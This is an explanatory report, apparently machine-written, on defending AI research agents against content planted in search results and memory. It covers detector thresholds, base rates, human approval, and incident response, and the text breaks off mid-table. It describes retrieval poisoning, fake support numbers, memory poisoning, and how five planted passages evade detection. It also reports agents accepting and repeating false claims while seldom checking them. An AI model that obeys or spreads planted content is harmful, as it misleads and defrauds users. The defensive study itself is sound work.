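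For now, data voids better explain most of the Pravda citations in these audits, but a campaign can still exploit those voids. When an agent gives a wrong answer, the operator can check whether the search returned any reliable source. If it did, the agent chose badly among its sources; if not, even a more capable model might have only the campaign's account to work with.

### Why comparing finished reports does not work

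All these audits depend on knowing the false claim in advance. To detect unknown false claims, an operator might compare a suspicious report with a clean report on the same question and look for unusual differences. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the research agents whose search results they had altered to include recommendations for invented products.

They compared every report that named an invented product with the report that the same agent had written without the planted text. They measured similarity using embeddings, so a score close to 1 means that two reports have nearly the same meaning. As a baseline, they measured the similarity between clean reports on different questions about the same topic.

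| Agent | Attacked and clean reports on the same question | Clean reports on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

The attacked reports were more similar to their clean versions than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. An alarm that flags reports outside the normal range for a topic would therefore miss most attacked reports. A second measure, which compares the texts word by word, gave the same result with smaller differences.

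The attack changes only a small part of the report, and the agent writes that part in its usual style. A similarity score for the whole text mostly reflects the unchanged sentences. It also gives no extra weight to a sentence that could cost the user money.

The comparison has a weakness, because reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. A stricter test would compare two clean reports on the same question, but Zhang and colleagues do not give that figure. Even with that test, the method would probably not work, since these agents word their searches differently each time and can return different recommendations without any attack. Operators also rarely have a report they know is clean.

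Checking the source of each recommendation is more specific than comparing whole reports, but it also produces false alarms. In the Austin example, the invented restaurant depended on a single Reddit thread, but each real restaurant in the published extract also had only one cited source.

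## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system acts. Raising the threshold interrupts fewer harmless questions but lets more attacks through. Harmless questions usually far outnumber attacks, so even a detector that did well in published tests can produce mostly false alarms when deployed.

In CoordGuard's adjustable mode, the system removes the most suspicious group of retrieved passages only if the group's score is above the threshold.

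### Calibrating on harmless questions

Operators rarely have examples of the next attack, but they have plenty of ordinary questions. Li and colleagues set CoordGuard's threshold using only harmless questions. They ran it on 500 of them and kept the scores. Each new question then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration questions, 500. The system intervenes when p is at most alpha, a limit the operator chooses. Suppose that 19 of the 500 harmless questions score at least as high as the question about the museum's founder. The p-value for the founder question is then 20 ÷ 501 = 0.04, so at an alpha of 0.10 the system removes the group of passages. If 120 harmless questions scored at least as high, p would be 0.24 and the system would keep the passages.

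The rule works because a harmless question from the same mix as the other 500 is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. Its chance of being in the top 50 is 50 ÷ 501, just under 10%. Alpha therefore limits the false positive rate, however the scores are distributed. In the test, CoordGuard acted on 5.4%, 9.6%, 20.6% and 30.8% of clean questions at alphas of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30.

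Some of these rates are slightly above alpha, which the rule allows. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets, while an operator usually has only one. With 500 questions and an alpha of 0.10, the true false positive rate for any one set will usually be between about 7% and 13%. A larger set narrows this range.

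The questions an operator treats as harmless may include a few unnoticed attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes a detector miss more attacks rather than raise more false alarms, because the hidden attacks have high scores and push the threshold up. Deleting all the highest-scoring questions would lower the threshold too far, because some of them are harmless. It is safer to have people check a limited number of these questions, perhaps 50, and remove only the confirmed attacks.

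The calibration questions should come from the agent's own work. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors of hidden commands on the text that tools return to agents, such as calendar entries and bank records. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one simulated environment and 66.9% in another. A different detector gave the harmless message "Password updated" the maximum score of 1.00. Calibrating either detector on web pages would not have revealed these false alarms.

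### Looser and stricter settings

With the e5 embedding and an alpha of 0.10, CoordGuard acted on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of clean ones. Attacks succeeded in 32.5% of exposed cases, down from 57.6% without a defence. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 32.8% to 30.8%.

Li and colleagues also tried several thresholds with the Contriever embedding:

| Setting | Accuracy on clean questions | Attack success among exposed questions |
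|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Acts on the top 5% of harmless scores | 33.0% | 44.4% |
| Acts on the top 10% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Acts on the top 20% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Lowest threshold that keeps accuracy above 30% | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Always removes the group | 25.4% | 21.1% |

The first few steps reduce accuracy only slightly. Acting on the top 20% of harmless scores instead of the top 5% prevents another 11 successful attacks per 100 exposed questions and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Even at the 20% setting, the loss of accuracy compared with no defence was small enough to be due to chance. The last step, to always removing the group, lowers accuracy by almost 5 points and attack success by less than 6.

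### When attacks are rare

The table does not show how many alarms will be right. That depends on the base rate, the share of all questions that are attacked:

share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Suppose an agent answers 100,000 questions and planted content reaches the model in 1 of every 1,000. At an alpha of 0.10, CoordGuard flags 51 of the 100 attacked questions and 9,990 (10%) of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 0.5% of its 10,041 alarms are correct.

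| Attacked questions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,100 | 9,000 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 510 | 9,900 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 9,990 | 0.5% |

Much more accurate detectors have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on their main test. When 1 input in 10 was an attack, 89% of its alarms were right. At 1 in 100 the share was 43%, and at 1 in 1,000 it was 7%.

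A stricter threshold helps, but the size of the calibration set limits how strict it can be. For half of the alarms to be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, CoordGuard would have to flag only about 1 clean question in 2,000 and still catch 51% of the attacks. With 500 calibration questions, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.002, so the strictest threshold that can still raise an alarm flags about 1 clean question in 500. Reaching 1 in 2,000 would take about 2,000 calibration questions, and CoordGuard would then catch far fewer than 51% of the attacks.

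The true base rate is hard to estimate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 1 in 124,000. This figure is a minimum because the search relied on known phrases, and it covers commands but not false claims. An agent also reads many pages for each question. People plant content on the subjects they want to influence, so the base rate may be close to zero for questions about a celebrity's birthday but much higher for questions about cancelling a subscription. An operator can calculate the share of alarms that would be correct at several plausible base rates instead of relying on one guess.

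False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a harmless task takes ten searches, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the task has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. In Liu's test, the detector that flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs would have interrupted 69.1% of harmless tasks.

### Which alarms may act alone

Automatic action can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false, because a false alarm may do little harm. At an alpha of 0.10, CoordGuard acted on 10 of every 100 clean questions but lost only about 2 right answers. In the example with 100 attacks among 100,000 questions, it would prevent about 25 successful attacks and lose about 2,000 right answers. Automatic removal would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least about 80 times as much harm as a lost answer. That may be true of an agent that makes payments, but probably not of one that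 answers trivia questions.

If 1 question in 10 were attacked, the alarm would prevent about 2,500 successful attacks and lose about 1,800 right answers. If a successful attack and a lost right answer were equally harmful, the alarm would break even at about 1 attacked question in 14. An operator might therefore let the alarm act alone on a subject that a known campaign is targeting, and use it elsewhere only to prompt a further check. An alarm can also act alone if it is almost never wrong, for example when a planted telephone number conflicts with the company's own records.

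Adding a second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second check recognises 90% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of harmless cases. It would keep about 46 of CoordGuard's 51 true alarms and about 100 of its 9,990 false ones, raising the share of correct alarms from 0.5% to about 31%. But the combined system would miss 54 of the 100 attacks instead of 49, because both checks would have to flag an attack.

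This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same cases, and calls such a pair ["one detector with extra latency"]. For CoordGuard, asking a model whether the passages look suspiciously alike would probably repeat the first check's mistakes about a product recall. Looking up who owns the websites would be a more independent check.

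The gain that *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates shrinks as the checks share more of their mistakes, and disappears if they share all of them.

A second check can be slow and expensive because it runs on only a fraction of the questions. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, gives a simple way to budget for it. If the first check sends 5% of harmless traffic to the second, the second costs more in total than the first once each run costs more than 20 first checks. At CoordGuard's 10%, the limit is 10 first checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence from misuse detection that combining a cheap check with an expensive one can achieve most of the expensive check's performance for little more than the cost of the cheap check.

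### What a threshold cannot fix

Moving the threshold trades false alarms for missed attacks, or the reverse, but does not make the score better at separating attacked questions from harmless ones. CoordGuard's AUROC was between 0.657 and 0.740, depending on the embedding, and adding other statistics about the same passages raised it by at most 0.015. Li and colleagues regard this limit as specific to their test.

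Calibrating a detector on harmless questions also controls only its false alarms and does not show how many attacks it will miss. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, calibrated two detectors on 500 clean questions to allow 1% false positives. Both detectors flagged unusual differences in relevance among the five retrieved passages. With one planted passage, each caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With five, they caught none of 96, and their AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. A single planted passage stood out from the legitimate ones, but five planted passages left no legitimate ones for comparison.

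Attackers who adapt to a detector generally lower its detection rate further.

### When to recalibrate

A threshold is valid only for the system that produced the calibration scores. One of Dahal and Xiong's detectors needed a threshold of 0.43 on HotpotQA and about 0.26 on Natural Questions to meet the same 1% false positive target. Using the HotpotQA threshold on Natural Questions would have missed more attacks, and doing the reverse would have raised more false alarms.

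Li and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change to the retriever, the embedding, the document collection or the number of passages retrieved. Between calibrations, they recommend monitoring how often the system intervenes and how many passages it removes. A sudden rise may indicate a campaign, but it could also come from a major news story that many honest outlets cover in similar words. Someone should therefore read a sample of the flagged passages before changing the threshold.

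Recalibrating keeps the false positive rate near its target, but the detection rate can still change. When planted passages had to pass both retrieval filters, CoordGuard acted on only 28% of attacked questions at the setting that flagged 10% of clean ones. If 1 in 1,000 questions were attacked, this lower detection rate would reduce the share of alarms that are correct from 0.5% to about 0.3%.

### What a detection claim should report

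Judging whether a detector would be useful takes more than a claim that it "stops 70% of attacks". The table lists the figures an operator needs, with CoordGuard's results using e5 as an example. The 31% is an estimate based on the exposure rate and the success rate among exposed questions.

| Figure | No defence | Alpha of 0.10 | Always removes the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
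| Attack success over exposed cases | 57.6% | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Attack success over all cases | 54.7% | about 31% | 16.2% |
| False positives (clean questions acted on) | None | 10% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clean questions | 32.8% | 30.8% | 19.2% |

The claim should also define what counts as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. With the defence, the number of responses that endorsed the attacker's answer fell from 35 to 11, as judged by a language model, with about 10 uncertain cases in each group. Counting every response that mentioned the answer would have missed this reduction, because the answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without the defence. Many of the defended responses mentioned it only to question or reject it.

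They recommend running every question four times, with and without planted content and, in each case, with and without the defence. This can reveal harm that an attack success rate does not show. For example, the same defence raised the number of responses containing the attacker's answer from 17 to 29 on clean questions.

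## What an agent can do when it suspects manipulation

When a detector flags retrieved material during a task, or the model itself notices something odd, the agent still has to answer the user. Most alarms are false, so the agent should first try responses that do little harm if the material is legitimate.

Developers' guidance is clearer about planted commands than about false claims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, says Claude should treat instructions in search results and documents as information, not as commands. It asks Claude to judge factual content by its source, so Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's equivalent document, which also gives instructions in outside text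 no authority by default. NPR quotes a passage from the Model Spec that tells the assistant to focus on evidence from reliable sources. This guidance helps little when a false claim appears on a site that looks reliable.

### Looking again

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually improve if the user asks them to take a "second whack" at a question and look at the evidence and sources. His advice is based on experience rather than measurement, but trying it takes only one more message.

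An agent that suspects manipulation may need to search for other sources as well as reread the pages it has. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) put one false article at the top of an agent's search results. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read that article and answered with 90% confidence, although another search would have found three true articles. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false answer, so finding true sources may not be enough.

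Seeking the original source is harder when a false page answers the question directly and the true evidence takes work to assemble. *DRNoise* (2026) tested research agents on 100 tasks of this kind. One plausible document with a false answer greatly reduced their accuracy, even though they could reach two sets of records that supported the correct answer. True evidence can also mislead agents. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), search agents given accurate facts about a slightly different question sometimes answered that question instead. Telling them to check each condition in the user's question reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

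In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often ten agents checked a suspicious claim. They cite a March 2026 television investigation that invented a fitness tracker, "Apollo-9", and published fake reviews of it, after which several chatbots recommended it. Their own test used 120 shopping questions and an offline collection of about 72,000 real pages, to which they added 770 pages promoting invented brands. These pages ranged from a simple version that contained only the claim to an elaborate one that supported it with ratings, certificates and user feedback.

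Under ordinary instructions, the agents independently checked an invented brand in about 2% of the cases in which they had come across it. A prompt urging caution raised this to 17%. The table shows how often four of the agents ended up recommending the brand, without and with that prompt:

| Agent | Bare claim | Claim with apparent support |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
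| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

Developers have since released stronger models, but the differences between these agents are a reason to test a caution prompt on the model being deployed before relying on it.

Bi and colleagues could identify only 23 runs with the caution prompt in which an agent accepted the claim and then checked it. The agent dropped the claim in 17 of those runs. They write in their abstract that checking rarely led to recovery, but this small sample suggests that agents seldom check a claim they have already accepted, and that a check often works when it happens. An alarm could therefore be useful just by forcing a check.

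The caution prompt added an average of 1.82 tool calls per question and increased the amount of text the models processed and wrote by 24.5%. It also made the answers of all ten agents less useful, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2. An operator can limit these effects by adding the prompt only after an alarm.

### Removing passages and replacing them

If the agent is still unsure after a second look, it can discard the suspicious passages. CoordGuard does this automatically, but on questions where an attack had worked, removal alone led to the right answer only 21.0% of the time. When Li and colleagues replaced the discarded passages with the most relevant ones from further down the search results, right answers rose to 40.2% and the attacker's answers fell from 12.2% to 8.3%.

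Refilling also helped when CoordGuard had removed honest passages that agreed with each other. On the questions where this happened, accuracy was 21.9% with no filter, fell to 14.5% after the removal and rose to 27.9% after the refill.

These results depend on the replacements being free of planted passages. In the main refill test, the planted passages were never in the lower search results, so the refill could not bring them back. When Li and colleagues forced the deleted passages into the pool of replacements, attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time. Choosing replacements unlike the deleted passages cut that figure to 9.7%. But in the main test this method found the right answer only 23.1% of the time, no better than choosing replacements at random, because true passages on a subject also resemble the planted ones.

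An agent that suspects manipulation should look for replacement sources somewhere the attacker is unlikely to control, such as an official register or a company's own website, because the next page of the same search may contain more of the same campaign. The agent can also set the suspicious passages aside instead of deleting them, and restore them if an independent source agrees.

### Blocking a whole class of sources

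Blocking all user-generated pages would stop someone from using a Reddit comment to influence an agent. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on their 176 questions with and without eight user-generated sites:

| | All sources | User-generated sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

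Co-STORM did not search more to make up for the missing pages. The quality score hardly changed, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that it captures the loss. A language model gave the score, which mainly reflects how well the agent's own model writes up whatever it finds. A report on cancelling a subscription could lose every first-hand account of what worked and still read just as well.

This makes it unclear how much blocking harms the reports, and the harm may not be large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but their measurements show only a slight decline. A better test would be to ask people who had the problem whether each report helped them. Blocking could also do more harm to OmniThink's reports, because OmniThink retrieves fewer pages and relies more on user-generated ones.

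Blocking by type of site also misses content planted on other types of site. The security company Aurascape reported in December 2025 that scammers had planted false airline support numbers on hacked government and university websites. An agent that blocked forums but trusted those domains would still have accepted the scammers' pages. Blocking a type of site temporarily, and only for the topic under attack, would exclude less useful content than blocking it permanently for all topics, but it would still miss hacked sites.

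### Telling the user

An agent can keep a doubtful source and tell the user who made the claim and what evidence is missing. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

A warning can also come too late in an answer, as it did in Meta AI's response about the false *Le Point* story. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such warnings are better than nothing but doubts they help much if readers must first scroll past several repetitions of the falsehood. The agent should open with its correction or doubt and state the claim only once.

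Too many warnings are also a problem. *Claude's Constitution* lists excessive caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. Describing the evidence is safer than warning of manipulation whenever something looks suspicious. For example, the statement "I found this only in two anonymous forum posts" is accurate whether the posts are planted or genuine.

Anthropic advises users to open the pages Claude cites, because they may contain context that the answer leaves out. Users can catch an agent's misreadings this way, but they can't detect a false claim by checking it against the planted page it came from. For a disputed claim, the agent should also name an independent source to check, such as the court that issued a ruling.

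### Declining to save the material

An agent that is unsure about a claim can still answer the current question without saving the claim to memory. Microsoft warns that an assistant treats instructions planted in its memory as the user's genuine preferences. A saved summary may also omit the agent's doubt about the claim.

An agent loses little by keeping suspect material out of its memory, because it can search again if the subject comes up. If it needs to record the dispute, it can write to a log that the operator reads but the agent does not retrieve from. This response fails when the agent suspects nothing, and it does not address notes already in memory.

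### Holding actions for a person

Some mistakes cannot be undone, so an agent should not make a payment based on a source it doubts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person either confirm a proposed action or take control and change its details first. The second option is better when the action is right but an account number may be false.

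Approval often fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the action would do. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they do not show how often approval prevents harm. They do show why people stop reading prompts, since some users would face hundreds in a session if the agent asked each time.

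Asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two versions of a coding agent's approval system. One asks its reviewer five times, and the reviewer reads each request. The other asks hundreds of times, and by the 300th harmless request the reviewer is approving everything, including the malicious request. Sending a person every alarm from a detector like CoordGuard could tire them in the same way. It is better for the agent to ask only when the action it is about to take would be hard to reverse.

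The evidence on experienced users is less discouraging. The Singapore report cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of reading every request. That can catch an agent that visibly departs from its task, but it may miss a payment to a false account, which looks like any other payment.

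The approval prompt must therefore show more than the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs. "Pay €400 to this account?" looks normal even if the account number came from a planted page. A better prompt would show where the number came from, whether the supplier's own records confirm it and whether the bank can reverse the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable and warning more strongly when it is not.

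A misled agent may also write a misleading approval prompt, one of the human-in-the-loop traps that Franklin and colleagues describe. The software can reduce this risk by copying the source's address and exact words from its logs into the prompt, instead of asking the agent to explain why the action is safe.

Companies can check whether their full-time reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends moving people between tasks and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work.

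### Who decides what a user is not shown

An agent that silently drops a source makes an editorial decision for its user. Many people would object if the source were a newspaper, though few would if it were a scammer's web page. As the Telegram study showed, an automatic rule can also remove far more sources from one side of a conflict than from the other.

The model's developer has the most influence, because its rules affect every agent built on the model. *Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidelines on how to weigh search results, and that it may not publish all its guidelines widely. Both make sense, because a developer can see patterns across many conversations that no single user could, and publishing an exact filtering rule would help people evade it. But outsiders would struggle to find a political bias in a rule they cannot read.

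*Claude's Constitution* allows operators to restrict what Claude discusses, but not to have it withhold information in ways that damage users' interests. Claude should also always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why. The same approach would work when an agent leaves out sources it suspects of manipulation, because it can tell users that it did so without revealing how it detected them.

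A reasonable arrangement is for the operator to publish, in advance, a policy on which kinds of source the agent may remove. The agent then follows that policy, tells users when it has removed something, and shows them the removed sources on request, unless the law forbids it. In political disputes, the agent should normally label a source instead of removing it, so that users know the source exists and can decide whether to discount it.

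### A worked case: finding a support number

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an airline's support number, call it and change a booking. The agent finds a directory, two blogs, a forum thread and a document on a university website. All five pages give the same number, but none of them belongs to the airline.

Agreement among sources proves very little. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a case in which someone asked Google for Emirates' US reservations number, and the AI Overview gave false numbers and cited ten sources, including what looked like government and university pages. The Dark Sourcery scheme also plants fake support contacts.

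But the number could be genuine. Legitimate directories copy a company's real number, so the five pages would look alike either way. CoordGuard might remove all five, and replacing them with results from the same search could bring back more copies.

The agent should therefore go to the airline's own website, using the address in the user's booking confirmation instead of one from the search results. What it finds there determines the answer:

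| Airline's website | Answer to the user |
|---|---|
| Lists the same number | The number, citing the airline |
| Lists a different number | The airline's number, with a warning that other pages give one it does not list |
| Offers only chat or email | That the airline lists no telephone number, and how to contact it |
| Refuses the agent's request | That the agent could not confirm a number, and where the user can look |

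If a company has no support phone line, an agent that assumes it must have one will keep searching until it finds a fake number. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes someone who called a supposed support number for Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service that offers support only by chat. The person who answered asked the caller to share their screen and accept a payment request.

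An agent can also search for the number itself. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* quotes a Washington Post story about a man who called a false Royal Caribbean number and gave his credit card details. The Post's reporter found the same number listed as the hotline of other cruise companies. Rival companies are unlikely to share a support line, so a match like this is strong evidence of fraud, though a number with no other matches may still be false.

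Asking a model whether a phone number is genuine does not verify the number. Willison (2024) describes a man who asked Meta's own chatbot whether a suspicious number was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot wrongly said it was, and he fell for the scam.

An agent that suspects a phone number was planted should say that the number is unconfirmed, and call it a scam only if it has further evidence, because wrong numbers are not always planted. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports that the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI models 178 questions about brands, and 36% of the phone numbers they gave did not match the brand's customer service page. Some of these may have been out of date or belonged to another department.

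If the agent cannot confirm the number, it should leave it out of the answer, because a hurried user might call it anyway. It should not save or call the number either, since whoever answers will probably ask for the booking reference and a card number. If the user still wants to go ahead, the approval prompt should say that the number comes from five unofficial pages and that the agent could not find it on the airline's website. A prompt that showed only the airline's name and the number would not help.

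## How operators investigate, correct and report

Suppose the agent did give out the planted airline number, and a user who called it complains a week later. The operator has to find out who else received the number, stop the agent from repeating it, and repair what harm it can. The table lists the steps in order, with the records each one depends on.

| Step | What the operator does | Records needed |
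|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Stops automatic deletion and copies the logs, memory and document index | Logs that go back far enough |
| Find | Lists the answers and actions that used the suspect pages | The pages and notes behind each answer |
| Contain | Blocks the pages and holds related actions | Actions still waiting to run |
| Remove | Deletes the material from the index, memory and saved answers | The origin of each entry |
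| Re-run | Repeats the affected tasks without the material | The original requests and settings |
| Tell | Contacts the affected users | Who received which answer |
| Share | Sends addresses and other identifying details to people who can use them | Exact text, addresses and dates |
| Check | Asks the questions again, at once and some weeks later | The answers from before the fix |

If people may still be calling the number, the operator should block it immediately, but should save a copy of everything before deleting anything.

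### What the agent must have logged beforehand

An operator can't recreate most of these records later, because web pages change and agents rewrite their notes. In their paper on monitoring, Zhang, Wang and colleagues list what to log for 14 kinds of threat. For planted content, the most useful records are each retrieved passage's address, rank, source, date of last change and hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the text. It can show that the text has changed but not what it used to say, so the operator also needs full copies of the most important pages.

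They also recommend logging every change to the agent's memory and labelling each answer with the memory entries the agent read. The operator can then find every answer that used a bad entry. Some of these records can reveal a problem before anyone complains, for example when the same document keeps appearing in results for unrelated questions.

Logs often expire while planted content is still in an agent's memory. Microsoft's sample searches for "Summarize with AI" links cover a week of events, or up to 30 days with a different setting. An assistant may keep a planted note much longer, so the record of the click may be gone by the time someone notices a biased recommendation. Operators should ideally keep records of memory changes for as long as the agent keeps the notes.

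Detailed logs are also a risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging software stores the customer's card number in plain text. The software should mask such details before it saves them.

Operators of closed commercial agents may be unable to log what their agents retrieve. The same paper recommends that cloud companies give their customers limited access to such records. Until they do, an operator who expects to investigate incidents has good reason to prefer a supplier that already provides these records.

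### Guidance on commands and guidance on false claims

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use separate categories for prompt injection, poisoned live data and misinformation, but they don't always keep them apart. One of their examples of misinformation is a planted document that ranks highly and misleads the agent. They call this "indirect prompt injection", although the example mentions no command. They exclude attacks on training data, and they propose a monitoring system but don't test it. They briefly advise operators to rank alarms by severity, trace the cause, and then contain the problem, for instance by disabling a connection or filtering answers.

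MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is more useful for describing an incident than for handling one. Microsoft classified the "Summarize with AI" prompts under the ATLAS entries for prompt injection and memory poisoning. Microsoft's definition of memory poisoning includes planted "facts" as well as instructions, so it would also cover a false telephone number that an agent had saved.

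OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, includes prompt injection, data poisoning and misinformation in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language model applications. But its entry on misinformation is mainly about errors that models make by themselves. NIST's incident-response guide, revised in April 2025, covers computer security incidents of every kind. An operator can follow its overall process but will have to add checks for false claims.

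### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

Retrieval logs show which passages the model received, but not which ones led to a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a method for identifying those passages. It starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported.

The system retrieves the top passages for the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one could have led to that answer. The prompt instructs the model to ignore background knowledge of the subject, because the aim is to find the cause of the answer. If the model flags three of five passages, for example, the system removes those three and searches again, which returns the two unflagged passages and three new ones. It then checks the new passages in the same way, and continues until it has five unflagged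 passages.

The repeated searches matter because a campaign may have planted more copies further down the results. If an operator had deleted only the first three planted passages, the fourth would have moved into the top five.

In the researchers' tests, RAGForensics accurately traced planted texts from three attacks on three datasets and withstood two further attacks designed to evade it. It could also distinguish planted texts from errors the model had learned in training, which matters because many of the wrong answers users report will have nothing to do with an attack.

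A flag does not prove that anyone meant to mislead the agent. The method should flag the Reddit joke about glue on pizza, for example, because it led to a wrong answer. A flag can also be wrong, since it depends on a model's judgement. Before permanently deleting a passage, the operator can compare answers with and without it, as with a suspicious memory note.

RAGForensics is designed for a document collection that the operator owns. On the open web, an operator can stop an agent from retrieving a page but usually cannot delete it. A research agent also writes its own searches, so the operator would have to trace each logged search as well as the user's question, which RAGForensics was not designed to do.

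### Making the correction last

Suppose an operator finds from its logs that the five pages with the false airline number reached the model while it was writing 400 answers, and that 150 of those answers gave the number. The operator should also search all other answers for the number, since pages nobody has identified yet may carry it. If that search finds another 30, the operator has 180 answers to correct. The other 250 of the 400 answers need no correction, though the agent may have saved the number to memory while writing them.

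Blocking the number is safer than blocking only the five pages, because the scammers can publish new pages. The operator must also delete saved copies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that mistakes a sarcastic remark in a meeting for a formal agreement and stores its summary in shared memory, where other agents treat it as fact. They suggest measuring how long a corrected entry takes to disappear from the index. A crawler may collect the same page again the next day unless the operator blocks the page in the crawler too.

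The operator should clean the agent's memory before rerunning the affected tasks. If the memory still contains a note to trust a certain website, the new answers may be as biased as the old ones. Microsoft warns that an assistant may extend this trust to strangers' comments on the site.

Users often can't discover the problem themselves. Microsoft points out that they may not realise someone has altered their assistant's memory, or know how to check. The operator should tell users which answer was wrong, give the correct one and explain what to do next, such as calling the bank if they gave a card number to the false help desk. The operator does not need to say who was responsible.

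Other organisations may be able to stop more of the campaign than the operator can. The airline can warn its customers, and the owners of hacked websites can remove the pages. Writing about the International Burke Institute, Brandt noted that Meta had disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta also found that the people behind the activity had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. An agent's operator would want to know this, because an agent may treat those sites as reliable.

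Indicators can remain useful long after they are published. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News", published four of its web domains and shared indicators with authorities and platforms. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operators were again running websites that posed as the same news outlets. But VIGINUM found that their use of AI-generated images had fallen sharply since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. Exact addresses are therefore usually safe to publish, but the details of a detection method may be better shared privately.

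To check that the fix has held, the operator should ask the original question in several wordings, because a fix that covers only the wording in the complaint may leave the problem in place for users who phrase the question differently. The operator should also check the answers after removing the sources, because GDI's test with excluded sites suggested that removal may not be enough. A few harmless questions on the same subject will show whether the block has removed pages that users need.

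### Rating the impact with the Breakout Scale

Investigators need to know which campaigns deserve the most attention, but they can rarely measure how many people changed their minds. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes rating an operation by how far its content travels. Analysts check whether the content stays on one platform and in one community or spreads to others, and whether it reaches traditional media and policy debates (Brookings, *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, 2020). Nimmo now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, which used five of the scale's six categories in 2026.

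| Category | How far the content has spread | Operation OpenAI rated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform and one community | Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" posts |
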